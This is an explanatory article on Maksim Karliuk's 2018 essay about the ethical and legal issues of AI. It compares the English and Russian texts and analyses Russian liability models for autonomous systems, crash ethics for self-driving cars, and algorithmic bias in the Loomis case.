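# Maksim Karliuk's 2018 essay "The Ethical and Legal Issues of Artificial Intelligence"

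## What is the essay, and how did it reach its readers?

"The Ethical and Legal Issues of Artificial Intelligence" is a short 2018 essay by the legal scholar Maksim Karliuk. It is about how ethics and law should deal with computer systems that learn from experience and then act in ways their makers did not foresee, and especially who should be responsible for the harm they cause. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow, published the essay in English on its website and in Russian in a printed collection of papers on AI. Karliuk was then a research fellow at the HSE–Skolkovo Institute for Law and Development, part of the Higher School of Economics, a Russian national research university.

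The choice of publisher probably explains a good deal about the form. At the back of the Russian collection, Karelov, Karliuk and colleagues (2018), *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта*, RIAC describes itself as a non-profit organisation that works out practical recommendations for the Russian ministries, agencies and other bodies involved in foreign policy. Its members are diplomats, business people, scholars, public figures and journalists. Its president at the time, Igor Ivanov, had been foreign minister from 1998 to 2004 and then secretary of Russia's Security Council until 2007. Presumably few of these readers knew much about the law of damages, and Karliuk wrote accordingly: there is a thought experiment, a river with legal rights and a goat in Siberian exile, and not much doctrine. (RIAC also notes that the views in the collection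 belong to the authors alone, so the essay is not a RIAC position, let alone a Russian government one.)

### The argument and its vocabulary

Modern law relies on people being able to predict conduct and trace it to somebody. Karliuk argues that autonomous systems, meaning programs or devices that perceive their surroundings and act without step-by-step human instruction, make both harder, and that no existing legal category fully solves the problem. He begins with ethics, applying the trolley problem (may you sacrifice one person to save five?) to self-driving cars. He then considers treating autonomous systems as ordinary property, animals, legal entities such as companies, or a "source of increased danger", a Russian civil-law category for hazardous activities such as driving, and finds a difficulty with each. Next he surveys regulation, briefly in South Korea and at more length in France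 and the European Union. He ends with the idea of making autonomous systems themselves liable. He reports the view that nothing fundamental prevents this, asks whether it is necessary or desirable yet, and calls for a balance between responsibility and innovation.

Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. Under fault-based liability, a person pays only if they caused the harm intentionally or carelessly. For example, a cyclist who rides into a pedestrian while reading a text message owes damages, but a careful cyclist does not if a falling branch knocks them into the pedestrian.

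Strict liability applies regardless of fault. Karliuk's example is the motor vehicle, under Article 1079 of the Russian Civil Code. If a car injures a passer-by, the operator must pay compensation even if they drove impeccably. Karliuk writes that the operator can avoid liability by proving that the injury resulted from force majeure (roughly, an event nobody could have resisted) or from the victim's own intent.

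Legal personality is the status of being able to hold rights and duties. Humans have it, and the law can give it to other entities. A bakery that trades as a company, for example, can own its oven, sign a lease and be sued in its own name, although nobody thinks the bakery has a mind. This matters to Karliuk because giving a robot legal duties would likewise not require anyone to show that it has intentions or free will.

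### From slides to print

Karliuk had already presented much of the essay's material in a talk at OpenTalks.AI, an AI conference in Moscow. The conference posted his slides on 1 March 2018 under the title *The 'Trolley Problem', Autonomous Agents And The Law* (2018). The nine slides include the essay's trolley problem, its example of the carmaker Mercedes, and its two legal difficulties, predictability and the ability to act independently without being liable. Karliuk listed four options for liability: treating robots as legal persons, as animals, as slaves or, with a question mark, as robots. On the last slide he asked which aims are at stake and whose interests prevail.

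Between the slide deck and the essay, Karliuk reduced the slave model to a historical remark that slaves had virtually no rights and counted as property. He dropped several questions about algorithms, such as whether insurers should have the power to audit them, or whether two interacting algorithms should lead to joint and several liability (where the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of those responsible). He added the distinction between pets and wild animals, the source of increased danger, the river, and the entire survey of national regulation, though he may well have said some of this in his talk without putting it on the slides.

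On Karliuk's earlier slide, the German transport ministry makes the manufacturer liable for a collision if the human has taken both hands off the steering wheel. The essay omits this condition, making the manufacturer responsible for any injury or loss of life. A reader who knows only the essay will think the German position was broader than the slide suggests.

Karliuk was scheduled to present a paper called *Artificial Intelligence: Challenging the Law* (2018) on 27 June 2018 at the ICON-S conference in Hong Kong, the annual meeting of the International Society of Public Law. Its abstract overlaps with the essay's opening almost phrase for phrase. Both describe autonomy in terms of how complex a system's tasks are, how much it can affect the world, and how far humans are losing the ability to understand, predict and control it. Both also call for a framework that would prevent risks without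 inhibiting innovation. Karliuk told the conference that the paper "proposes new approaches", but he presents none as his own in the essay.

The web essay describes the AI strategy that President Emmanuel Macron presented in late March 2018, so Karliuk finished it after that date, some weeks after the Moscow slides went up. He calls the strategy a recent example, which suggests he finished not very long after Macron spoke. The wording alone does not show whether the essay came out before or after the Hong Kong conference.

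The Russian text came out in RIAC's Working Paper No. 44/2018, a sixty-page collection by Karelov and four colleagues with a print run of 350 copies. Karliuk's chapter is the last, on pages 49 to 55, after chapters on narrow AI, whether AI is a blessing or a threat, "AI nationalism" and the future of work. The introduction concentrates on great-power rivalry and a possible arms race in AI, with ethics and law as a further topic, which roughly matches their share of the volume.

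RIAC presented the working paper at a conference in Moscow on 6 November 2018 to AI specialists, foreign-policy experts, military officers, business people, officials and journalists. The third session's topics included the legal regulation of AI. An English page for the collection, Scheftelowitsch, Karliuk and colleagues (2018), *International and Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, appeared on 18 December. RIAC also ran Karliuk's chapter as a separate English web essay, as it did with Dmitry Scheftelowitsch's opening chapter, *Artificial Intelligence: Time of the Weak*.

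### Where the English and Russian texts part

Anyone who quotes the essay in English should know that the Russian text differs from it, in places enough to change the argument.

The clearest case concerns animals. Karliuk says that the rules on animals suit harmless pets, then mentions a proposal to borrow the stricter rules on wild animals instead. In English, the calls for this come from "more developed legal systems", which suggests countries with more advanced law. In the Russian of Karelov and colleagues, the proposal is *for* "more developed systems", meaning more capable machines, since Karliuk uses "systems" for the machines throughout. Only the Russian version fits what comes next, because in both languages Karliuk then asks how one could draw such a line, given the peculiarities of AI. That question makes sense only if the line divides machines rather than countries. It looks very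 much as if a translator added the word "legal".

The English and Russian versions also differ by one adjective in the passage on making AI more open. The English describes algorithms as "discrete" and mostly trade secrets, where the Russian word is *закрыты*, "closed". "Discrete" means separate or distinct, which doesn't fit here. Perhaps it is a misspelling of "discreet", which would be closer to the Russian. Either way, the passage means that outsiders cannot look inside the algorithms.

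The third difference matters more and is harder to explain. In the English version, Karliuk ends by asking what goals we pursue in developing AI and how effective "it" will be. In the Russian, he asks another question between these two, "Whose interests should prevail?" By asking it, he concedes that makers, users and victims want different things and that somebody has to lose, whereas in the English the search for balance reads like a technical exercise of settling the goal and then measuring the results. The question cannot have been an afterthought, because he had put it on a slide by 1 March. Either it dropped out of the English or he restored it when the text went into the working paper, but the two versions don't show which.

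There are smaller differences as well:

| Passage | Russian text | English text |
|---|---|---|
| What most people underestimate | the systems' real autonomy | their "real level of automation" |
| Who pays under the animal analogy | the person who did the damage, "who is the owner of the autonomous agent" | the person who did the damage |
| Sectors in the French strategy | health, transport, environment, defence and security | health, transport, "the environment and environmental protection", security |
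| Proposed EU robotics agency | would run a register of robots and supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise | would run a register of robots |
| An American defendant's challenge to a sentencing algorithm | he challenged it without success, since he had not seen its secret criteria | the court rejected his appeal because the criteria were secret |

Not all of these are mistakes. The words about the owner and about the agency's expertise read like additions or cuts by someone who knew the subject, and Karliuk or an editor may have revised the text between versions. But the words about the owner matter, because without them English readers learn only that whoever inflicted the damage must pay, and have to guess who that is when a machine inflicted it.

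"Environmental protection", by contrast, looks like a slip. The Russian *оборона* means military defence, but it comes directly after "environment", and a hurried translator could have read the two words as one phrase. The change in the sentencing case is more serious. On the most natural reading of the Russian, the defendant complained because of secrecy, but in the English secrecy is the court's reason for turning him down, which would be a much stranger thing for a court to say.

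The web page's layout also distorts the essay. Karliuk attributes to others the view that there are no fundamental reasons against making autonomous systems liable for their actions, using the words "according to this line of thought". RIAC's editors made the sentence a display quotation but omitted those words. Somebody who skims the page will take the view as Karliuk's own, though he only reports it and immediately expresses doubts about it.

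The Russian chapter is also easier to check because it has 24 footnotes, compared with 12 numbered notes in the English version. Most of the extra footnotes cite the press reports and official documents behind the examples, including the article on Mercedes, the New Zealand statute on the river and the newspaper story about the sentencing case.

### Reception

RIAC's own pages document 350 printed copies, a conference audience in Moscow, and five readers who gave the English essay an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. Searches found no reprint of the essay, in the online magazine *Modern Diplomacy* or elsewhere, no published criticism, and no scholarly article or course reading list that cites it. Some citations may well exist, since searches tend to miss footnotes that refer to a think tank's web page. But there is no evidence here for calling the essay influential or widely circulated.

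The closest parallel to Karliuk's essay is in a Russian textbook for master's students in law, Filipova (2025), *Правовое регулирование искусственного интеллекта* ("Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence"), now in its third edition at the state university of Nizhny Novgorod. Filipova lists four models for treating AI systems in civil law: as a source of increased danger, as a special kind of property like animals, as an "electronic person" modelled on the company, and as an "electronic agent" with limited legal capacity. The first three overlap with Karliuk's list. She cautions that the existing rules on animals were made mainly for pets, which ordinarily should not cause harm, and her sentence in Russian is nearly the same as his.

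Filipova does not name Karliuk in that passage or include him in her bibliography of 285 items. Both cite a 2017 article by the Russian lawyers Vladislav Arkhipov and Viktor Naumov on robots, will and legal personality, which Karliuk gives as his source for the proposal to treat robots like animals. Both may have taken the caveat about pets from that article, so the similarity does not necessarily show that Filipova drew on Karliuk's essay.

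## Who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm?

The central legal problem in Karliuk's essay comes from Peter Asaro's *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016). Asaro, a scholar at The New School in New York, pointed out that designers of learning machines may have no feasible way to foresee what the machines will do, and that the law cannot hold the machines themselves accountable for the harm they cause.

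Foresight matters because courts deciding whether a manufacturer is liable ask whether it knew of a danger, whether a reasonable person would have foreseen it, or whether standard industry practice would have revealed it. Engineers can test a machine before it goes on sale if it has stopped learning by then. If it keeps learning afterwards, its behaviour comes to depend on data that nobody chose. Asaro doesn't think this alone defeats the law, since whoever introduced the unpredictability could still be made to pay. But when a machine acts by itself, there may also be no person whose conduct explains the harm. With most products there is such a person. Someone who uses a hammer as a weapon is liable for the attack, and a car's owner is responsible for replacing worn brake pads. Asaro compares the problem to that of parents, who may have to pay for what a small child does but usually not for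 what an adult son or daughter does, because adults, unlike machines, can answer for themselves.

Karliuk adopts both points and cites Asaro for them. He also takes his opening description of autonomy almost word for word from Asaro's paper, without citing it there.

Suppose a courier firm in Moscow owns a delivery robot that learns from its own trips that cutting through a courtyard saves time. One morning, as it comes out of the courtyard, it knocks down a pedestrian, who needs treatment costing 400,000 roubles and loses 600,000 roubles in earnings. The firm had serviced and supervised the robot properly and had no reason to think the new route was dangerous. Who owes the pedestrian the 1,000,000 roubles?

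### Property and animals

Karliuk first suggests treating AI systems as objects of copyright or as ordinary property. His objection is that property does not normally act against its owner's will. (Copyright would in any case only settle who owns the robot's software, which is no help to the pedestrian.)

The general Russian rule on harm is Article 1064 of the *Civil Code of the Russian Federation, Part Two*. Karliuk quotes its requirement that the person who inflicted the harm compensate for it in full, but he leaves out the next paragraph, which exempts anyone who proves that they were not at fault. The burden of proof is therefore on the firm, which owes the pedestrian nothing if it shows that it was careful. In our case it can do so, and she bears the whole loss unless she has insurance or a claim against the manufacturer. That claim might fail too. The Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo,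 in *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), considers it far from clear whether a machine's capacity to adapt can count as a product defect.

Animals seem a closer comparison because they are property that acts by itself. Karliuk explains that under Article 137 of the Civil Code the general rules on property apply to animals, so liability again falls under Article 1064. If so, the firm has the same defence and the pedestrian still gets no compensation.

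In the Russian text, Karliuk adds that the person who inflicted the harm "is" the owner of the autonomous agent. Article 1064 itself does not mention owners, although it allows other laws to make people pay for harm they did not inflict. For example, the Code makes employers pay for harm caused by their employees (Article 1068), parents for harm caused by children under 14 (Article 1073), and guardians for harm caused by legally incapable adults (Article 1076). None of the neighbouring articles makes a person pay simply because they own an animal or a machine.

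A court could still hold the owner liable by treating the decision to send the robot out, or a failure to control it, as the owner's own harmful act, which is a reasonable way to read Karliuk's addition. But liability would then rest on the owner's own conduct, so even under the Russian wording, the courier firm would pay only if it could not prove that it had been careful. Treating the robot as a young child would not help the pedestrian either, because parents can also avoid liability by proving that they were not at fault.

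Karliuk also objects to the animal model because criminal law does not allow courts to extend legislation by analogy. This is a good reason not to punish anyone under rules written for animals, but it has no bearing on compensation. He also argues that the rules on animals were made mainly for pets, which people can reasonably expect to be harmless.

He therefore considers the proposal to apply the rules on wild animals to more capable machines (the English version is garbled here). Asaro explains the difference with a tiger, whose keeper is strictly liable for any damage it does if it escapes. If Russian law treated the robot like Asaro's tiger, the firm or its insurer would have to pay the 1,000,000 roubles, however careful the firm had been.

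It is hard to decide which machines should be treated as dangerous, like tigers. People can usually tell a tiger from a spaniel, and a spaniel will not turn into a tiger. Asaro points out that somebody would have to determine whether an advanced AI system was properly domesticated and would stay that way, and its owner may not know how far it can change itself. Our robot might have passed every test on the day it was delivered and changed since. Karliuk raises the same question more briefly. Both also worry that strict liability would expose producers to large, uncertain risks and slow the adoption of useful machines. This is plausible, but neither offers evidence of how large the effect would be.

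### Sources of increased danger

In Russian law, Article 1079 already imposes a form of strict liability that doesn't depend on comparing machines to animals. If a court applied it to the delivery robot, the courier firm would owe the pedestrian 1,000,000 roubles, however careful the firm had been.

Karliuk mentions the defences of force majeure and the victim's own intent, but the Code has others. If a firm proves that somebody unlawfully took the robot out of its possession, the thief pays instead, though the firm may also have to pay if it was to blame for losing the robot. The article leaves open whether a hacker who steers the robot remotely has taken it out of the firm's possession. Gross negligence by the victim can also reduce the award under Article 1083. If the pedestrian had been lying drunk across the courtyard exit, the court could reduce her 600,000 roubles for lost earnings,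 but it could not refuse compensation altogether, because she suffered an injury to her health. It also could not reduce the 400,000 roubles for treatment, because a victim's fault does not count against expenses of that kind.

Whoever lawfully possesses the dangerous thing pays, even if someone else owns it. If the courier firm leased its robot, the firm would pay rather than the leasing company. If the firm's insurer paid 700,000 roubles, Article 1072 would require the firm to pay the remaining 300,000. If the robot had collided with a car and the collision had injured the pedestrian, she could claim against the possessors of both.

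Karliuk objects that somebody must identify which AI systems are sources of increased danger, a problem he compares to telling pets from wild animals. The article is of limited help here. It lists vehicles, mechanisms, high-voltage electricity, atomic power, explosives, strong poisons and building work, and then adds "etc." Bidyanova (2023), writing in the law journal of Chelyabinsk State University, calls the list illustrative. She also reports that the jurist O. A. Krasavchikov divided sources of increased danger into physical, chemical, physico-chemical and biological ones. None of these categories depends on whether the source can learn.

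This suggests that the problem is more manageable than Karliuk makes it sound. Under Article 1079 a court has to judge how dangerous an activity is to people nearby, and for a delivery robot that depends largely on its weight, speed and surroundings. A 300-kilogram machine on a busy pavement could qualify as dangerous even if it followed a fixed route, while a program that recommends films presumably would not, however much it learned. A light robot moving at walking pace may be a harder case, but courts can deal with hard cases, and legislators can add a type of machine to the list.

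Among the existing Russian rules Karliuk considers, Article 1079 helps the pedestrian most. It also removes much of Asaro's difficulty, because a person can be liable without having foreseen the robot's route. Oddly, Karliuk does not repeat his worry about slowing innovation here. Liability under Article 1079 is also strict, so if strict liability would deter people from building robots under the wild-animal rules, it should deter them under this article too.

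### Legal entities

Another approach is to make the robot a legal person, as a company is. Karliuk observes that the law can give rights to almost anything. His examples are a 2017 New Zealand law that made the Whanganui River a legal entity, with the corresponding rights, powers and obligations, and a 2000 decision of the Supreme Court of India that did the same for the Guru Granth Sahib, the main sacred text of the Sikhs. He adds that legal systems hold companies responsible without first deciding whether they have free will, so he sees no need to find free will in a robot either.

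The river and the book show that lawmakers have great freedom in deciding what counts as a legal person. They are little help in deciding who should pay for accidents, because neither causes accidents through its own actions and people have to represent both in court.

Karliuk, following the Polish legal theorists Bartosz Brożek and Marek Jakubiec, objects that a company's acts always originate with people, even when nobody can identify which ones, whereas a robot's acts may not. Under Article 1068 of the Russian Code, for example, a company pays for harm that its employees inflict in the course of their work.

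Karliuk overgeneralizes, though, when he adds that companies are criminally liable only if someone identifies the individual who acted for them. Brożek and Jakubiec claimed this only about some legal systems, such as those of France and Poland, and noted that in others, such as Germany's, nobody can prosecute a company at all.

No human chose the courtyard route, so there may be nobody to blame for it. But people at the courier firm decided to buy the robot and put it on the street, and the firm earned money from its deliveries. Those facts are arguably enough to justify making the firm pay the pedestrian. So the objection is stronger as an argument about blame than about compensation.

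A more practical difficulty is that the robot has no money. A company can usually pay something because its shareholders have put in capital and it earns an income. If the robot were a legal person with 250,000 roubles, the pedestrian would win her case but still be 750,000 roubles short. The firm might prefer this, since it could keep the profits and leave the robot with the debts. Pagallo reports that opponents of robot personhood fear people would use robots in this way to shield themselves from liability.

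The robot's defence is also unclear. Under Article 1064 it could try to prove that it was not at fault, but lawmakers would have to decide what counts as fault in a machine. They might compare its driving with that of a careful human or a better-designed robot. Asaro, who doubts that company-style personhood solves the problem, also asks who the defendant would be. If a thousand robots run copies of the same program, the legal person might be the robot that hit the pedestrian or the program they all share.

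### Liability of the machine itself

In his Moscow talk, Karliuk went further and considered holding autonomous agents directly liable. He described intention and free will as the alleged differences between humans and machines, and his solution was to treat them as things we attribute to each other rather than things that exist in reality. The idea comes from the legal theorist Jaap Hage, whom he cites in the essay.

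Hage argues that we don't observe other people's intentions the way we observe a house or a birthmark. We conclude that someone meant to do something when their behaviour is understandable and we see no outside force causing it. He sees no scientific reason to think that an intention, as a mental experience, moves anyone's muscles, although the brain states that accompany it may well do so. If agency and responsibility are things people attribute, then people can attribute them to machines, as they already do to organisations.

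Although this can be done, Hage judges whether it should be done by its consequences. He asks whether liability would change the agent's future behaviour, influence other agents, or satisfy people who want wrongdoers to answer for what they did. For liability to change the delivery robot's behaviour, the robot would have to consider it when choosing a route, and take a slower one to avoid a blind corner. If a programmer built in extra caution, the programmer would be responding to the threat of liability, not the robot. Hage knew of no working system that could take liability into account itself, though he thought people could probably already build one.

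The essay omits this account of intention. Karliuk argues only that liability does not require intention or free will, and gives companies as an example. This is a different argument, and easier to accept, because a reader can agree with it without holding any view about the human mind. Karliuk then reports that nothing fundamental rules out direct liability, doubts whether it is desirable yet, and suggests that it might be more effective to make programmers or users liable. These points closely follow the closing paragraph of Hage's article. Karliuk adds his own worry that making programmers or users liable could slow innovation.

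Brożek and Jakubiec replied to Hage in the same journal issue. They agree that intention is something people attribute and that lawmakers could technically make a robot liable, but they deny that such a law would work. They argue that legal responsibility has to make sense to the people who live under it, who understand conduct through everyday ideas such as belief, desire and intention. To illustrate this, they ask readers to imagine a likeable new friend, Mr Y, who turns out to be an android. They think most of us would stop feeling sorry for him when his boss mistreats him and would no longer see him as the author of his actions. A law that made him liable would therefore, in their view, have no effect in practice. They accept that attitudes may change but expect this to take a long time.

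Karliuk cites Brożek and Jakubiec for the point about companies and Hage for direct liability, but he doesn't mention that Brożek and Jakubiec reject Hage's conclusion.

The reply seems stronger about punishment than about compensation. Punishing a robot would look absurd to people who don't think it did anything wrong. But the law of damages already departs from everyday ideas of blame. Article 1079 requires even a careful driver to pay, and people can understand that rule. If a robot had a fund, an order to pay the pedestrian from it might not trouble anybody. The prediction about Mr Y is also supported only by a thought experiment and some research on how children see robots.

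The question is unsettled even for punishment. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch explore holding AI criminally liable when it causes serious harm by itself and no identifiable human criminal is behind it. They draw on corporate and strict criminal liability to address the objection that a machine cannot have a guilty mind.

### Electronic personality

The European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics asked the European Commission to consider a range of legal solutions. One option, in paragraph 59(f) as Pagallo quotes it, is that the law might eventually recognise robots, or at any rate the most advanced autonomous ones, as "electronic persons" that would have to compensate people for the harm they do. Karliuk discusses the resolution at some length, as well as robots as legal entities, but he never mentions the paragraph that connects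 the two. The omission is surprising, because the paragraph would have shown his readers that politicians were already considering the most radical of his models.

In April 2018 a large group of experts in AI, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing the proposal. They argued, among other things, that a robot, unlike a company, has no people behind it to represent and direct it. Karliuk makes essentially the same objection. He finished the essay sometime after late March, so he may have written it before the letter appeared.

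Scholars continued to discuss the idea. Ziemianin's *Civil legal personality of artificial intelligence* (2021) noted that the rules on liability for fault and risk are older than AI. In Russia, Filipova's textbook still listed an "electronic person" modelled on the company among its four options in 2025.

Pagallo thinks that much of the debate rests on a confusion between full legal persons, who have rights of their own, and legal agents, whose dealings have legal effects. He sees the same confusion in paragraph 59(f), where it is unclear which of the two the Parliament had in mind. He points out that slaves in ancient Rome were not legal persons but were accountable to some degree in business. The head of a household could give a slave money or property, called a *peculium*, to trade with. Karliuk mentions slaves only to show that the law can withhold rights, whereas Pagallo uses them to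 show that a legal system can let someone do business, with money set aside for the purpose, while denying them personhood.

Pagallo therefore recommends that lawmakers seriously consider new forms of accountability for robots in contracts and business, perhaps backed by registers, insurance or a modern *peculium*, but rule out full personhood for the foreseeable future. He was unimpressed when Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, in October 2017. The new forms of accountability could work well for a shop that orders goods through a robot, since the shop can check how much money backs the machine before dealing with it. The pedestrian could not do this because she never made a contract with the robot. Pagallo puts accidents like hers in a separate category, which requires working out new kinds of human responsibility for what machines do.

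## What does the essay say about ethical choices, bias and principles?

Karliuk begins with ethics because many legal decisions depend on how people interpret ethical questions. His ethical examples are about what a machine should do when it cannot avoid hurting somebody or has to judge people, whereas the courtyard case was about who pays after an accident.

### From the trolley to the car

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people tied to the track. You can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Karliuk thinks there is no clear-cut answer about whether to pull it. He then replaces the trolley with a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash, and asks whether it should protect its passengers, the pedestrians or neither.

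Karliuk adds that social groups answer differently. His example is Buddhist monks, who he says are overwhelmingly willing to sacrifice one person for five even in a more complicated version. The Russian text cites a 2017 article in *The Atlantic* by Alexis Madrigal about the work of the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene. The complicated version is the footbridge case, where you can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Most people refuse, but when Xin Xiang, a researcher who worked with Greene, put the case to Tibetan monks, most of them approved of pushing. Greene explained that they thought the killing could be justified if the person's intention was pure. They were one group of monks in one Buddhist tradition, and their reason is hard to apply to a car, which has no intentions.

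Much better evidence appeared in October 2018, probably after Karliuk had finished writing, when Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine in *Nature*. Karliuk mentions this Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare. The site had collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each scenario offered two outcomes, which could differ in the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness or social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

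The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and several mainly Muslim countries, than in the Southern one, which included much of Latin America. People in more individualistic countries cared more about the number of lives saved.

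The sample was enormous but self-selected, and many of the participants were young, male and university-educated. Awad and another group of colleagues later put three versions of the trolley problem to 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country people found pulling the lever more acceptable than pushing someone off the footbridge, though the share who accepted each sacrifice varied a lot. So Karliuk is right that groups differ, but they seem to differ more in how readily they accept these sacrifices than in how they rank them.

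It is less clear that any of this helps someone design a car. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the trolley problem is a poor model for crash programming, because the person at the lever decides alone, knows exactly what each choice will do, and need not think about legal responsibility. A carmaker plans years ahead with regulators and others for situations whose risks it can only estimate, and someone will be held responsible for the result.

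Speed also matters more than the puzzle suggests. On a dry road, a car braking hard needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, but only about 5 from 30. A car that slows down before a blind crossing will often avoid the dilemma. Its designers still face an ethical question, because a car that gives a cyclist more room may have to move closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts some risk from one person to another. The car shifts risk like this on every trip, whereas unavoidable crashes are rare.

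### Mercedes and the German rules

Karliuk writes that representatives of Mercedes said outright that their cars would put passengers first. His source is a 2016 article on the website *Inverse*, headlined with the claim that the cars would kill pedestrians over drivers. The story began that October, when one manager, Christoph von Hugo, told *Car and Driver* that if you know you can save one person, you should save the one in the car. Daimler, which then owned Mercedes, soon objected that the reports had misrepresented him and stated that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. Karliuk, writing well over a year later, does not mention Daimler's response.

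According to the essay, the German transport ministry replied at once that it would be illegal to base such a choice on a set of criteria. In his Moscow slides, Karliuk had given two further rules: a car should damage property rather than injure people, and it should never distinguish between people by categories such as age or race. The transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, had proposed these rules in September 2016, before the interview with von Hugo, so they were not a response to Mercedes, though the ministry may also have responded separately.

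By the time Karliuk wrote, Germany had gone further. In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. It rejected any choice between victims based on age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also held that those who create the risks of driving must not sacrifice uninvolved people, which contradicts the position attributed to Mercedes. The commission did not think a standard rule could settle real dilemmas in advance, but it accepted that programming a car to reduce total injuries might be justifiable.

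A 2021 German law on driverless vehicles made part of this a technical requirement. The system for avoiding accidents must give human life the highest priority, and if it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. This rules out the preference for the young found in the Moral Machine experiment, however many people share it. But the law does not specify which way a car should steer if there is one pedestrian on each side.

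### Social credit and the price of a victim

Karliuk suggests that other countries might choose differently. He describes China's Social Credit System as rating citizens by how law-abiding and useful they are, and asks what would stop the government from making cars sacrifice people with low ratings. He argues that face recognition and access to the right databases would make this possible.

He presents this as a hypothetical, but the system he describes differs from the one researchers have found. Vincent Brussee of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, has explained, among others, that China has no single national score for every citizen. The system consists largely of blacklists and regulatory records on companies. People on the courts' blacklist for failing to obey judgments, for example, can be barred from buying plane tickets. Some cities have given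 residents points, but under their own local rules. A car would therefore have no national rating to look up, although a government determined to rank victims could presumably use a blacklist instead.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, opposes any use of AI for social scoring. The standard is voluntary, so it would not stop a government that wanted to use AI this way.

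In one of his slides, Karliuk notes that the law of damages bases compensation on lost earnings, and gives this as an example of bias that exists before any algorithm does. This bias could lead to a similar result without social ratings. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians, who would suffer the same injuries and need treatment costing 400,000 roubles. One would lose 600,000 roubles in earnings and the other 200,000, so compensation would be 1,000,000 roubles for the first and 600,000 for the second. If the manufacturer had programmed the car to keep compensation as low as possible, and the car could estimate incomes, it would hit the poorer pedestrian.

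### Bias and the Loomis case

Karliuk describes two ways bias enters an algorithm. The system may learn stereotypes from society, or its developers may pass on their own. Predictive policing, which Karliuk mentions on a slide, is a good example of the first. If people in two districts carry drugs equally often but the police search twice as many people in one, the records will show about twice as many offences there. A program trained on those records will send more officers to that district, where they will find more drugs.

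Karliuk also writes that algorithms cannot be neutral and become more efficient the more they discriminate. This is true in the sense that a bank's program is useless if it cannot tell applicants apart, but it is hard to decide which differences the program may use.

Karliuk's legal example is an American defendant who received a long prison sentence on the basis of an algorithm's prediction that he might reoffend. The case is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by supervision. Among other things, the judge referred to a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that had rated Loomis a high risk.

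Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process. He could not check the score's accuracy because the company treated its method as a trade secret. The score also described groups of similar offenders rather than him, and the program took his sex into account. Secrecy was therefore one of his grounds for the challenge, as the Russian text suggests. The English text wrongly gives it as the reason he lost.

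The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the information that went into the score, much of which came from his own answers and public records, even though he could not see how the program weighed it. The trial judge also had other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed the same one without the score. The court accepted that including sex as a factor made the predictions more accurate, and it found no proof that the judge had relied on that factor.

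However, the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required reports containing the scores to carry warnings. The warnings cover, among other things, the secrecy of the method, the lack of a completed validation study for Wisconsin's population, and research that raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. Karliuk mentions none of these limits. He relied on a *New York Times* article from June 2016, published about three weeks before the ruling.

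*Loomis* is also a weak example of bias, because the case was mostly about secrecy and individual treatment. Better evidence came from the news organisation ProPublica, which in 2016 examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not charged with new crimes, the program had wrongly labelled black defendants higher-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

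Both can be right. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and the police later rearrest 40 people in the first and 30 in the second. A program labels 50 people in the first group high-risk and 25 in the second. In each group, the police rearrest 60% of those labelled high-risk and 20% of the rest, so the label means the same thing in both. But the program wrongly labels 20 of the 60 people who are not rearrested in the first group, and only 10 of the 70 in the second. To call the program fair or unfair, somebody has to decide which comparison matters more.

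Karliuk takes his remedy from the French AI strategy, which drew on a report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani. The remedy has three parts: transparent algorithms that people can test and verify, a definition of the ethical responsibility of those who work in AI, and an advisory committee on ethics. France later established a pilot national committee on digital ethics, and Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025), in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, list its work among the prominent examples of ethical guidance.

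The first proposal would help most with a program like COMPAS. An auditor could submit pairs of invented defendants who differ only in sex or address and compare their scores, without the company having to publish its method. A validation study could check the predictions against outcomes in Wisconsin. Neither would tell Loomis the reasons for his score. UNESCO goes further, recommending that people be able to obtain the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and ask a member of staff to review and correct it. It also warns that a lack of transparency may infringe the right to a fair trial.

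### Four principles and no order of priority

The essay's discussion of ethics ends with four principles from the code for robotics engineers in the European Parliament's 2017 resolution. Beneficence means that robots should act in people's best interests, and non-maleficence means that they should not harm people. Autonomy means that people should interact with robots voluntarily. Justice means that the benefits of robotics should be distributed fairly.

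"Autonomy" here means the human's autonomy, which can confuse readers because everywhere else in the essay the word describes machines that act without instructions. The two kinds of autonomy can conflict, for instance if a care robot decides by itself to stop a patient from leaving the house.

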